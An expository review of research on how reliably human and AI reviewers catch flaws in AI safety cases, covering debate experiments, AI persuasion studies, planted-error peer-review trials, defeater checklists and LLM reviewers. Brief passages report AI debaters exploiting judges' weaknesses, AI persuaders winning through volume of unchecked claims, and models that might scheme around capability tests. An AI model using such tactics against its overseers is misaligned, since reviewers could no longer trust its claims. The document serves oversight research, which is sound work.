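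A second advocate might help because the judge hears the other side's evidence, or because the two sides rebut each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) makes it possible to compare the two effects. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0% after hearing two who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, and 65.7% after a debate. Hearing the other side produced more than half of the gain on hard questions and nearly all of it on easy ones. A regulator that can't organise a debate could commission a separate document arguing that the system is unsafe.

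In the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, quotations from the story helped the judges, but arguments added nothing, possibly because the judges could look at the story. They chose the wrong answer 20.7% of the time when they saw quotations with arguments and counter-arguments, and 17.5% of the time when they saw only the quotations, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 84% and 88% in the table depend on two conditions that safety reviews rarely meet. Both debaters had read the whole story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues say that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

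### When the judge lacks knowledge or skill

A reviewer who can see every document may still not understand them. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering maths, logic and science questions alone. The weakest judge, a small model named Gemma 7B, did better alone. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

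The two studies with human judges are more encouraging. In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by 7 points, while consultancy, which uses a lone advocate, slightly lowered it. Accuracy among people with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy, so the advocate persuaded some of them to abandon correct answers.

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides in turns of at most 100 words. Their judges improved by 16 points after debate, to 57.6%, which is only a little better than guessing. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

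Debate therefore seems to help people who lack relevant knowledge, though they end up much less accurate than judges whose only disadvantage is that they can't read a story. Part of the reason may be that a verified quotation gives a judge a fact to rely on, while a judge who hears two confident accounts of an unfamiliar technology may have no way to check either.

Models were less predictable judges than people. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 with no planted beliefs answered most questions correctly before seeing any arguments. It did worse after arguments from one advocate and after a debate between two, though the drop after debate was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An AI reviewer might therefore abandon a correct objection when a more capable model argues against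 it. Estimating human error rates from tests with model judges is also risky, given these results.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which every oversight method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did better than the other methods at a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system. Most of the experiments in the table only instruct the models to debate, but Carro and colleagues mention newer work in which models trained to win debates also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

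None of these experiments compares specialists with novices on the same arguments, which Wen and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. The indirect evidence is that stronger models generally judge better, and that some people are better judges than others. The top half of the judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the best two made no mistakes in 36, although some of that may be luck.

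### When the advocate chooses the side

A developer usually argues that its system is safe because it believes so, not because it was randomly assigned that position. Kenton and colleagues studied a closer equivalent, "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it selects as correct. It selected the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

The judge was about equally likely to agree with the consultant whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong. Such approvals can look accurate, but only because the consultant is usually right. If a regulator approved safety cases in the same way, its approvals would be only as reliable as the developer.

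Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing when the first advocate had chosen wrongly, but also somewhat more likely to reject a correct choice. For safety cases, this would mean that reviewers accept fewer flawed cases and reject more sound ones, which is usually preferable when a flawed case could cause catastrophic harm.

### Changing opinions and raising donations

Current models can be far more persuasive than the GPT-4 of 2023. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved opinions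 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them still left a gap of 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The limits reduced the claims to about 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an earlier study that also found that factual content mattered more than tailoring a message to its reader.

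The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (0.05).

In the last study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

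None of these figures is a false acceptance rate, because the outcomes they measure aren't clear errors. Policy proposals have no answer key, so changing your mind about one isn't necessarily a mistake, and giving 21 pence more to a charity certainly isn't. The participants were online volunteers who were asked to have a conversation, not to look for errors, and nobody presented the opposing case. A technical reviewer looks for errors and can refuse to accept a claim without evidence.

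The finding about false claims is more relevant because a safety case can contain hundreds of claims, and a reviewer who can't check them all may also treat quantity as a sign of strength. Greater knowledge may offer only modest protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Regulators could limit the length of a safety case or require developers to rank their claims by importance, but nobody has tested whether either measure would make reviewers more accurate.

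AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked them again five to ten months later. A reviewer who decides straight after a developer's presentation may be deciding when its influence is near its peak. Waiting wouldn't necessarily improve the decision, because the reviewer may also forget the details.

### How far to trust a confident judge

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the human judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. The judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies tended to be overconfident. In the COVID-19 study, consultancy tended to raise confidence whether or not the judge was right.

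Judges who were very confident after a debate still made mistakes. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 88% of the debates where they reported at least 95% confidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, where the judges lacked knowledge rather than access to a story, those who reported at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time. A regulator that acted only on highly confident judgements would still make many mistakes, and it could not use most of its reviewers' judgements.

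Training a model on human approval can also make people's confidence in their judgments less reliable. After this training, the readers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. The programming students became more likely to accept wrong programs with 75% confidence. Their confidence may have been lower than the readers' because they knew the problems were hard.

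Incentives can make judges more cautious. In their second study, Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that abstaining was the best choice for judges who were less than 75% sure. Among those who read arguments and counter-arguments, wrong choices fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but correct ones also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. If a regulator treated abstentions as rejections, it would accept fewer flawed safety cases but also reject more sound ones.

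### Weeks, colleagues and questions

All of these judges worked under conditions that no serious regulator would choose, so their error rates are probably higher than a regulator's reviewers would have for flaws that are visible in the document. Michael and colleagues, for example, used QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to search the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The researchers selected the questions for this contrast, so it exaggerates the benefit of time in general, but readers with more time can clearly find things they would miss in a hurry.

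In Parrish and colleagues' pilot, judges were about as accurate with 60 seconds as with 120. Neither limit is long enough to read a 5,000-word story. Extra time probably helps most once judges have enough to read the source itself.

Judges also sometimes stop a debate too early. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could ask for another round in exchange for a small score penalty. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped as soon as they changed their minds. A regulator could guard against this by waiting for one more reply whenever a reviewer's opinion changes.

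Judges gained little from working in groups. Carro and colleagues report that majority voting after a debate raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but individual judges were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Voting therefore added about one point, and weighting votes by confidence added about four. Letting judges discuss the question for 3 to 10 minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. A review team has far longer to talk, and its members can divide the work and bring different specialities, neither of which this experiment tested.

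Discussion can also spread mistakes. When Carro and colleagues put seven copies of one model on a panel, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). On panels of different models, they gave up correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). In three-member panels of identical models, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. These judges were all models, so the results may not apply to people, but they support the earlier advice that reviewers should read a case separately before discussing it.

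In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a transcript. The opposing debater may already have raised what the judge would have asked. Questions matter more when there is no opponent, and in some of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, a persistent judge extracted the decisive evidence. But those judges could question only the person who was trying to deceive them. A regulator might also be able to question the engineers who ran the tests and ask for the original logs. Apollo's interviews with OpenAI staff should give some evidence of how much this helps.

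## Experiments with errors planted in documents and safety arguments

Medical journals have run tests that come closer to a regulator's work than the experiments described so far. Journal reviewers read a technical document at their own pace, write down what is wrong with it and recommend whether to accept it. To test them, editors put known errors into a paper and count how many each reviewer reports.

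### Errors planted in medical papers

The BMJ, a general medical journal, introduced eight errors into a paper it had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Godlee and colleagues report in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) that the 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the errors. Some reviewers did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition changed how many errors they found.

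The journal then ran a larger trial. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. They disguised the papers' origins and added nine major and five minor errors to each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. The reviewers knew it was a study, had three weeks for each paper and took around two hours to review it. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* did about as well in a similar test, missing two-thirds of ten major errors.

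Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that the reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error, and warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context. The nearest equivalent to a context error in a safety case is probably a mismatch between the test conditions and the setting where people will use the system.

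Readers also miss errors that take only arithmetic to find, and few check the arithmetic unless prompted. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial. Some were impossible percentages. In a group of 200 patients, each patient is 0.5% of the group, so no subgroup can be 18.1%.

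Some reviewers were much better at finding errors than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article about peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first BMJ paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 at most. Callaham and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers whose reports editors rated highly noticed twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how many flaws they noticed, so a regulator that hires the toughest reviewers may not get the ones who notice the most.

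### Finding errors and reaching the right verdict

Reviewers can miss most of the errors in a paper and still reject it. In the BMJ trial, reviewers without training found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of these reviewers recommended rejecting it. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for papers this bad.

Part of the explanation is that a reviewer can stop looking after finding enough to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had unknowingly taken part in the BMJ's experiment with eight planted errors. She told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, named three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She would have scored at most three out of eight in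 the experiment, even though her verdict was right.

Stopping early is sensible for a journal that wants to reject a paper, but it is riskier for a regulator, because the developer can fix the three listed flaws and resubmit. The remaining flaws will tend to be harder for the reviewer to see, and the reviewer may find none of them on a second reading.

The number of errors matters too. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, roughly the rate on the first BMJ paper, and notices each independently of the others. The reviewer will notice at least one error 95% of the time if the paper contains nine, 64% if it contains three, and 29% if it contains one. Schroter and colleagues say that the BMJ would not usually send its reviewers papers this poor. A safety case that skilled people have polished for months might contain a single decisive flaw, so a 76% rejection rate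 is probably far too optimistic.

The remaining 24% is not a false acceptance rate, because reviewers could also ask for major or minor revisions. Similarly, a regulator that sends a safety case back for more evidence has not accepted it. In the *Annals* test, only about 7% of reviewers recommended acceptance.

Reviewers who notice similar numbers of errors can still differ in how often they recommend rejection. In the 1998 experiment by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who did not know the authors' identities noticed about as many errors as those who did, but had about half the odds of recommending rejection. If half of the reviewers who knew the authors' identities had recommended rejection, about a third of the others would have done so. A trial that counted only errors would have missed this difference. However, the uncertainty range just reaches "no difference", so the result could be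 chance.

### What training changed

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a day-long workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. They posted a second group a self-study package on the same material and gave a third group no training. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that.

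| Group | Major errors found, second paper (of 9) | Recommended rejection, second paper | Major errors found, third paper (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error on the second paper. By the third, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well the groups had done at the start. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers partly caught up, not because the trained ones got worse. The untrained reviewers may have improved with practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find.

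The effect on verdicts lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Training may have made reviewers stricter more than it made them better at finding errors. The trial can't settle this because all three papers were bad, so greater suspicion and better judgement would both have led to more rejections. The difference matters to a regulator because indiscriminate strictness also makes reviewers reject more sound safety cases.

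Other attempts at training have been no more successful. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials, with 616 reviewers in total, of workshops, self-study, mentoring by senior reviewers and feedback from editors. It found no effect on the quality of reports, although the trials' results varied a lot. Schroter and colleagues suggest trying something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study. A short briefing on how to read AI safety cases seems unlikely to help much on its own.

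### Two readers and three safety arguments

Greenwell and colleagues studied published safety arguments without planting errors in them. Nobody knows how many faults those arguments contain, so the study can measure how far two readers agreed but not what share of the faults they caught. The table leaves out one objection that the readers later withdrew.

| Safety argument | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Distinct faults |
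|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Nuclear waste store in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only 8 of the 45 faults were found by both readers. The first argument repeats one bad inference, and counting it only once leaves 31 faults, of which 5 were found by both readers. The repeats therefore don't explain the low agreement.

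Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, gives a rough estimate of how many faults both readers missed. In the whole-airspace argument, B found four of A's ten faults, which suggests that B catches about 40% of all faults. If B's eight faults are 40% of the total, there are about 20. The two readers found 14 between them, so they missed about six. This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others obscure, the true number is probably higher.

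The typical fault was a premise irrelevant to its claim. For example, one claim in the aircraft argument is that there is enough evidence that the design of flight-crew training is valid. Three of its four premises show only that someone has specified various aspects of the training, not that the design is any good. A developer could make the same mistake by listing its safety procedures as evidence that a model is safe.

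Reader A had more experience with logic and found more kinds of faults. That fits the idea that training in argument helps, but a comparison of two people is very weak evidence. It also can't show how novices compare with specialists in the system under review.

Greenwell and colleagues built their taxonomy from five general lists of fallacies, each with 32 to 107 entries. They removed fallacies they thought unlikely in a safety argument and merged near-duplicates, which left 33. They grouped these by the kind of argument they occur in, so that a reviewer can look up a fallacy without already knowing what is wrong. For example, a reviewer checking statistical evidence would look in the mathematical group, which includes drawing conclusions from samples that are too small or unrepresentative.

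The entry for arguing from ignorance matters most for inability arguments. It covers claims based only on a lack of evidence against them, such as a claim that no other hazards exist because nobody has reported any. The same reasoning is acceptable if the author cites a sufficiently thorough search that found nothing. Reader A's withdrawn objection concerned this fallacy, so even someone trained in logic can misjudge it. When the claim is that an AI system lacks an ability, whether the reasoning is acceptable depends on how hard the testers tried to draw that ability out, and a reviewer needs some technical knowledge to judge that.

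Greenwell and colleagues also assumed that safety arguments contain no emotional appeals, so they removed fallacies such as "style over substance", which is very close to the problem of a persuasive but flawed case.

They planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would identify fallacious safety arguments, with some reviewers using the taxonomy and others working without it. The scores of the second group would show how well unaided reviewers do, and comparing students with engineers would show whether professional experience helps.

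### How much another reviewer adds

Adding reviewers looks like an easy way to catch more errors, since the two readers found such different faults. How much it helps depends on whether reviewers miss the same errors. The table shows the chance that at least one reviewer notices a given major error, assuming each reviewer alone notices 29% of major errors, as on the first BMJ paper.

| Reviewers | Misses are independent | Three of the nine errors are invisible to everyone | Everyone notices the same errors |
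|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 45% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 29% |
| 5 | 82% | 63% | 29% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 29% |

In the middle column, each reviewer has a 43% chance of noticing each of the six visible errors. The first two columns stay fairly close for one to three reviewers. Beyond three, extra reviewers add little in the middle column because they mostly find the same six errors again. A regulator can't tell from one reviewer's success rate which column applies.

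Ten reviewers who have only the document would be no more likely than one to discover a withheld test result, while a single reviewer with the test logs might find it in an afternoon. A regulator with a fixed budget should therefore choose reviewers who differ in knowledge and access before adding more reviewers of the same kind. An AI model is a cheap extra reviewer, but *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers also often miss substantive errors.

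Extra reviewers, like the extra checks in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, also produce more mistaken objections. If five independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of objecting to a sound case, and any objection blocks it, they will block 41% of sound cases. Greenwell and colleagues' readers guarded against this by agreeing on a final list of objections.

### A trial with planted flaws in AI safety cases

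The medical trials had no sound papers, and Greenwell and colleagues had no answer key. To learn how often reviewers accept flawed AI safety cases, researchers would need both. They could write a sound case and then make copies that each contain one flaw. For the cyber case in the first section, the versions might be:

| Version | What the researchers change | Can a reader find it in the document? |
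|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing | There is nothing to find |
| Missing link | Remove the claim that the test tasks stand in for real attacks | Yes |
| Shifted term | Let "uplift" mean skill in one claim and risk in another | Yes |
| Poor match | Test the model without tools that attackers will have | Partly, with technical knowledge |
| Missing hazard | Delete one attack scenario | Only with a list from elsewhere |
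| Withheld result | Leave out the tests on which the model did well | No |

The sound version of the safety case is the hardest to produce, because nobody knows for certain what a frontier model can't do. The researchers could instead use a small model they had trained on a narrow set of skills. The safety case for that model would be less realistic, but they could be much more confident that its conclusion was true and that the evidence supported it.

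To measure the effect of persuasive writing separately, researchers could have two writers draft each version of the safety case. One would aim for plain, accurate prose, and the other would earn a bonus whenever a reviewer accepted the case. Both would have to keep the flaw in the flawed version. The difference in false acceptance rates between the two drafts of the flawed case would show how much persuasive writing contributes. The sound case would need a persuasive draft too, or reviewers might learn to reject anything that reads well.

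The participants should include officials with no AI background, safety engineers from other industries and people who evaluate AI models for a living. Within each group, half would get only the document, and half could also request test logs and question the writer. Comparing the results would show whether novices with this access do better than experts without it, which would help a regulator decide whether to spend money on access or expertise.

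Each reviewer would accept the case, reject it or ask for specific further evidence, and give reasons and a level of confidence. Scorers who don't know the reviewer's group would judge whether the reasons identify the planted flaw. They should count rejections for mistaken reasons separately. When the flaw is the withheld result, asking for the complete test records should count as a success. The researchers should also record mistaken objections to the sound version and the time each review took.

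Reviewers should see a mix of sound and flawed cases without knowing the proportions. No reviewer should see two versions of the same case, because comparing them would reveal the flaw. The researchers would therefore need several unrelated cases.

Finding enough specialists would be difficult. The trial would need roughly 120 judgements of flawed cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false acceptance rates of 30% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. If each participant judged three flawed cases and three sound ones, each group would need at least 40 people, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Forty specialists in AI evaluation are a large share of a small field, and many of them already lack the time to review real models.

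## Tests of checklists, formal methods and AI assistants for reviewers

Specialists are scarce, so a regulator may get more from helping the reviewers it already has. The aids range from a page of questions to AI models that write objections. Proponents usually demonstrate these aids on an example, and very few have measured whether reviewers who use them accept fewer flawed cases.

### A checklist of doubts

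Barrett and colleagues wrote a checklist of 19 defeaters, with examples from cyber inability arguments. Four concern fallacious reasoning, six uncertainty about the future, three completeness, and six the biases of the case's writers. The questions are meant for developers, but a reviewer could ask them too. The table adapts three of them to the cyber case in the first section.

| Entry | Question | What it could expose | What the reviewer needs to judge the answer |
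|---|---|---|---|
| Circularity | Does any part of the case assume the conclusion it supports? | The testers designed the tasks on the assumption that the system can't hack | An account of how they designed the tasks |
| Overconfidence | Has the developer compared its test methods with independent ones? | Similar methods have failed to draw out abilities that a model had | Knowledge of other evaluations |
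| Availability | Did the developer look beyond the risks that first come to mind? | A missing attack route | A list of hazards from another source |

A reviewer with no technical background can ask all three questions, but will have trouble recognising a bad answer to the second or third. For the third, the checklist's example of good practice is to include a threat that nobody in the literature has discussed, which a checklist can't include for the reviewer to look up. Some entries are also too easy to satisfy. For "unknown unknowns", the suggested response is to admit the limits of the evidence and plan to monitor for surprises, which a developer can do even if its system is unsafe.

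The checklist is therefore most promising for flaws that a reviewer would recognise but might not think to look for, such as a term that changes meaning. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the checklist but don't report a trial of it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman suggest giving people checklists of defeaters as an alternative to having AI models find them. Checklists also cost almost nothing, so a trial of an AI assistant should include a group of reviewers who have only a checklist.

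Barrett and colleagues also propose that developers first investigate the defeaters that are likely to prove justified, would do the most damage to the case and would take the least effort to check. A reviewer short of time could use the same order. In the method Barrett and colleagues follow, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. A reviewer can therefore show that a claim is unsupported by raising a specific doubt that the developer can't answer, without having to prove the developer wrong.

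### Structured expert judgement

Reviewers can't resolve every doubt by reading the documents. For example, the cyber case may depend on whether executives would shut down a profitable system within a day. One way to estimate how likely that is is the Delphi method. Experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested this panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one set of questions, and forecasting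 public events is a different task from judging a safety argument.

The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the defeater that a model might scheme to get around the training meant to reveal its abilities. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

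They value this reproducibility because human experts often disagree. But 50 copies of one model can give the same wrong answer every time. The panel had also avoided extreme probabilities on the forecasting questions, so the narrow range may reflect that tendency more than the defeaters. The weighting is also a problem because it gives the most influence to the copies that changed their estimates least between rounds, even if the others had given them good arguments for changing.

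### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues combined such estimates using Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed for building and assessing safety cases. Its product rule multiplies the probabilities that each claim and assumption is true. Its sum-of-doubts rule adds the probabilities that each is false and subtracts the total from one.

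They tried both rules on the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. For illustration, they assigned probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three main supporting claims and further probabilities to the assumptions behind them. The product rule gave 20%. The sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. The two rules give similar results when every part is close to certain, but few parts of an AI safety case are that certain.

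Both rules also give lower scores to more thorough cases, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. If a developer examines ten attack scenarios and is 99% confident that each is under control, the product rule gives 90%. If it examines ten more and is equally confident about each, the result falls to 82%. A developer could therefore improve its score by leaving out a hazard. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to correct for this by adjusting the figure by hand, but then the figure again depends on someone's opinion.

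Earlier techniques had worse problems. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques and found cases where nine of them gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example to check. Several techniques could hide missing evidence or evidence of danger. For example, if an argument covers 21 hazards and 20 are fully under control, a plain average of the scores is 95% even if nobody has done anything about the last one. Some results also depended on how the analyst happened to divide up the hazards.

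Only two of the twelve techniques had any empirical support. In an experiment on one of them, 31 master's students judged how strongly various premises supported a conclusion, using five levels of confidence. The answers from the technique's formula differed from the students' by around one level, which is about as much as the students' own answers changed when they judged the same argument again. But the researchers had used the same data to set up the formula, and agreement with the students doesn't show that either is right. The evidence for the other technique was a survey of opinion rather than a test of accuracy. Of the 21 safety experts surveyed, 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral.

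Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to escape this critique because assessors apply the numbers only to cases they have already judged sound, and because the rules are conservative. This answers the averaging example, since multiplying the numbers gives zero if one hazard is uncontrolled. It doesn't help with a hazard that nobody listed. The reviewer must also judge whether the case is sound before doing any arithmetic, and that judgement is the hard part for someone with limited expertise.

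They also caution that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them for comparisons. Practitioners seem even more sceptical. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. A regulator that set a pass mark of, say, 95% would mostly encourage developers to raise their estimates. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which doubts matter. A reviewer can change one estimate at a time and investigate the claims that move the total most.

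### What logic can check

Formal logic can check whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The seven-day claim shows how this helps. It rests on three supporting claims:

- monitoring detects a new kind of attack within one day
- staff revise the safety case within five days of that
- the system goes offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false

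The argument is valid only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. A reader might miss this assumption because the numbers add up to seven. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state it as a separate claim, so a reviewer who knows nothing about cyberattacks can ask what happens if the revised safety case isn't signed until after a weekend.

Logic cannot show that the premises are true. The evidence for the last step is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and Barrett and colleagues raise the defeater that the company may not follow the procedure under pressure. The argument would still be valid if that happened.

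Anyone can make a flawed argument valid by adding a premise that the existing premises are enough to establish the conclusion. A valid argument can therefore still contain the typical fault that Greenwell and colleagues found, a premise irrelevant to its claim. It can also omit a hazard, if a premise states that the list of hazards is complete. Formalising the case would at least put the doubtful assumption in writing, but the reviewer would still have to judge it.

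Software can check the structure of a large case much faster than a person can, for example by looking for evidence that supports no claim. But first someone has to translate the prose into logic. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025), by the co-designer of Assurance 2.0, describes an attempt to automate this translation. Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into simple statements with a subject, a verb and an object, and then back into English.

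| Result after translation there and back | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Minor differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

In one case, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". If such errors occurred independently at this rate, a safety case with 20 claims would have a 93% chance of containing at least one. Translating back into English reveals many of these errors, but not all. Bloomfield gives the example of the title "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb. If the model supplied "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the translation back would repeat the mistake. A logic checker would then treat it as a premise that the assessment was adequate, when the developer had said only that it was performed.

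More capable models probably make fewer of these errors, and Bloomfield expects a richer logical language to help. He also describes a more ambitious use of formal methods, in which experts write a general theory of how to support a certain kind of claim and software builds the argument from it. For AI, one such theory might set out everything a developer must show before test tasks can stand in for real attacks. Specialists could examine the theory once, and ordinary reviewers would only need to check that it applies to their case. This would share scarce expertise sensibly, though Bloomfield warns that the theories are hard to understand.

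He also lists the lack of studies on how people would review such cases as one doubt about the approach. None of the work described here measures whether reviewers catch more flaws with a formal version of a case than with the prose alone.

### Language models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. They collected five published examples, including cases for a medical infusion pump, a self-driving car component and the security of a messaging server. The models reviewed four, and the fifth served as a worked example. The cases had between 24 and 76 elements, whereas a real assurance case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages.

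The models applied four criteria from the standard for a common diagram notation:

1. Can a reader follow how the evidence connects to the main claim?
2. Is the structure free of errors such as circular arguments and unsupported claims?
3. Is the wording complete and unambiguous?
4. Are the premises together strong enough, and what defeaters could undermine them?

Yu and colleagues turned each criterion into rules that required the model to identify the faulty element, describe the issue and suggest a fix. They tried plain prompts, prompts with these rules, and prompts with the rules and a worked example. They ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

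No answer key existed, so one of the researchers graded the reviews by hand from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), following guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. The averages in the table combine the grades for how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were. The last two columns cover only the fourth criterion, with the rules and the worked example.

| Model | Average, plain prompt | Average, rules and example | Criticism: informative | Criticism: useful |
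|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 1.20 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 1.20 | 3.55 |

The rules and example helped every model. The last two columns show that the models explained their criticisms of the arguments very well, but that the criticisms were only moderately useful. This is a concern for anyone who plans to give such a tool to a novice, because a reviewer who struggles to tell a sound safety case from a well-written one may also struggle to tell a useful objection from a well-explained one.

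In the infusion pump case, two claims had the same label, one that the pump's design prevents overinfusion and one that it prevents underinfusion. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the first as unsupported. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support, although the second had plenty. The models also reported problems with outside documents that Yu and colleagues had not given them, and they missed some unfinished parts of the arguments.

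With plain prompts, three of the models could spot elements that broke the notation's naming rules, but they sometimes stopped mentioning these when given detailed step-by-step instructions. People who work through a checklist may likewise become less alert to problems that aren't on it, which would be worth measuring in a trial.

Each model also rated the quality of the cases. The average ratings were similar, but agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are rough because there were only four cases, but they suggest that a regulator that let one of these models decide could get a different decision from another.

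Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The more lasting problem is that the study had no answer key of known flaws, so its results don't show what share of the flaws the models caught or how often they objected to something sound. The study also didn't compare people reviewing the cases with and without the models' help.

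### Hits and false alarms

Graydon and Lehman found the same gap across the field. Of 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, eight reported some test of whether the approach worked. Some tests asked the model questions about notation, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others checked whether it could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and its output fully matched more than half of the defeaters on a human-made list.

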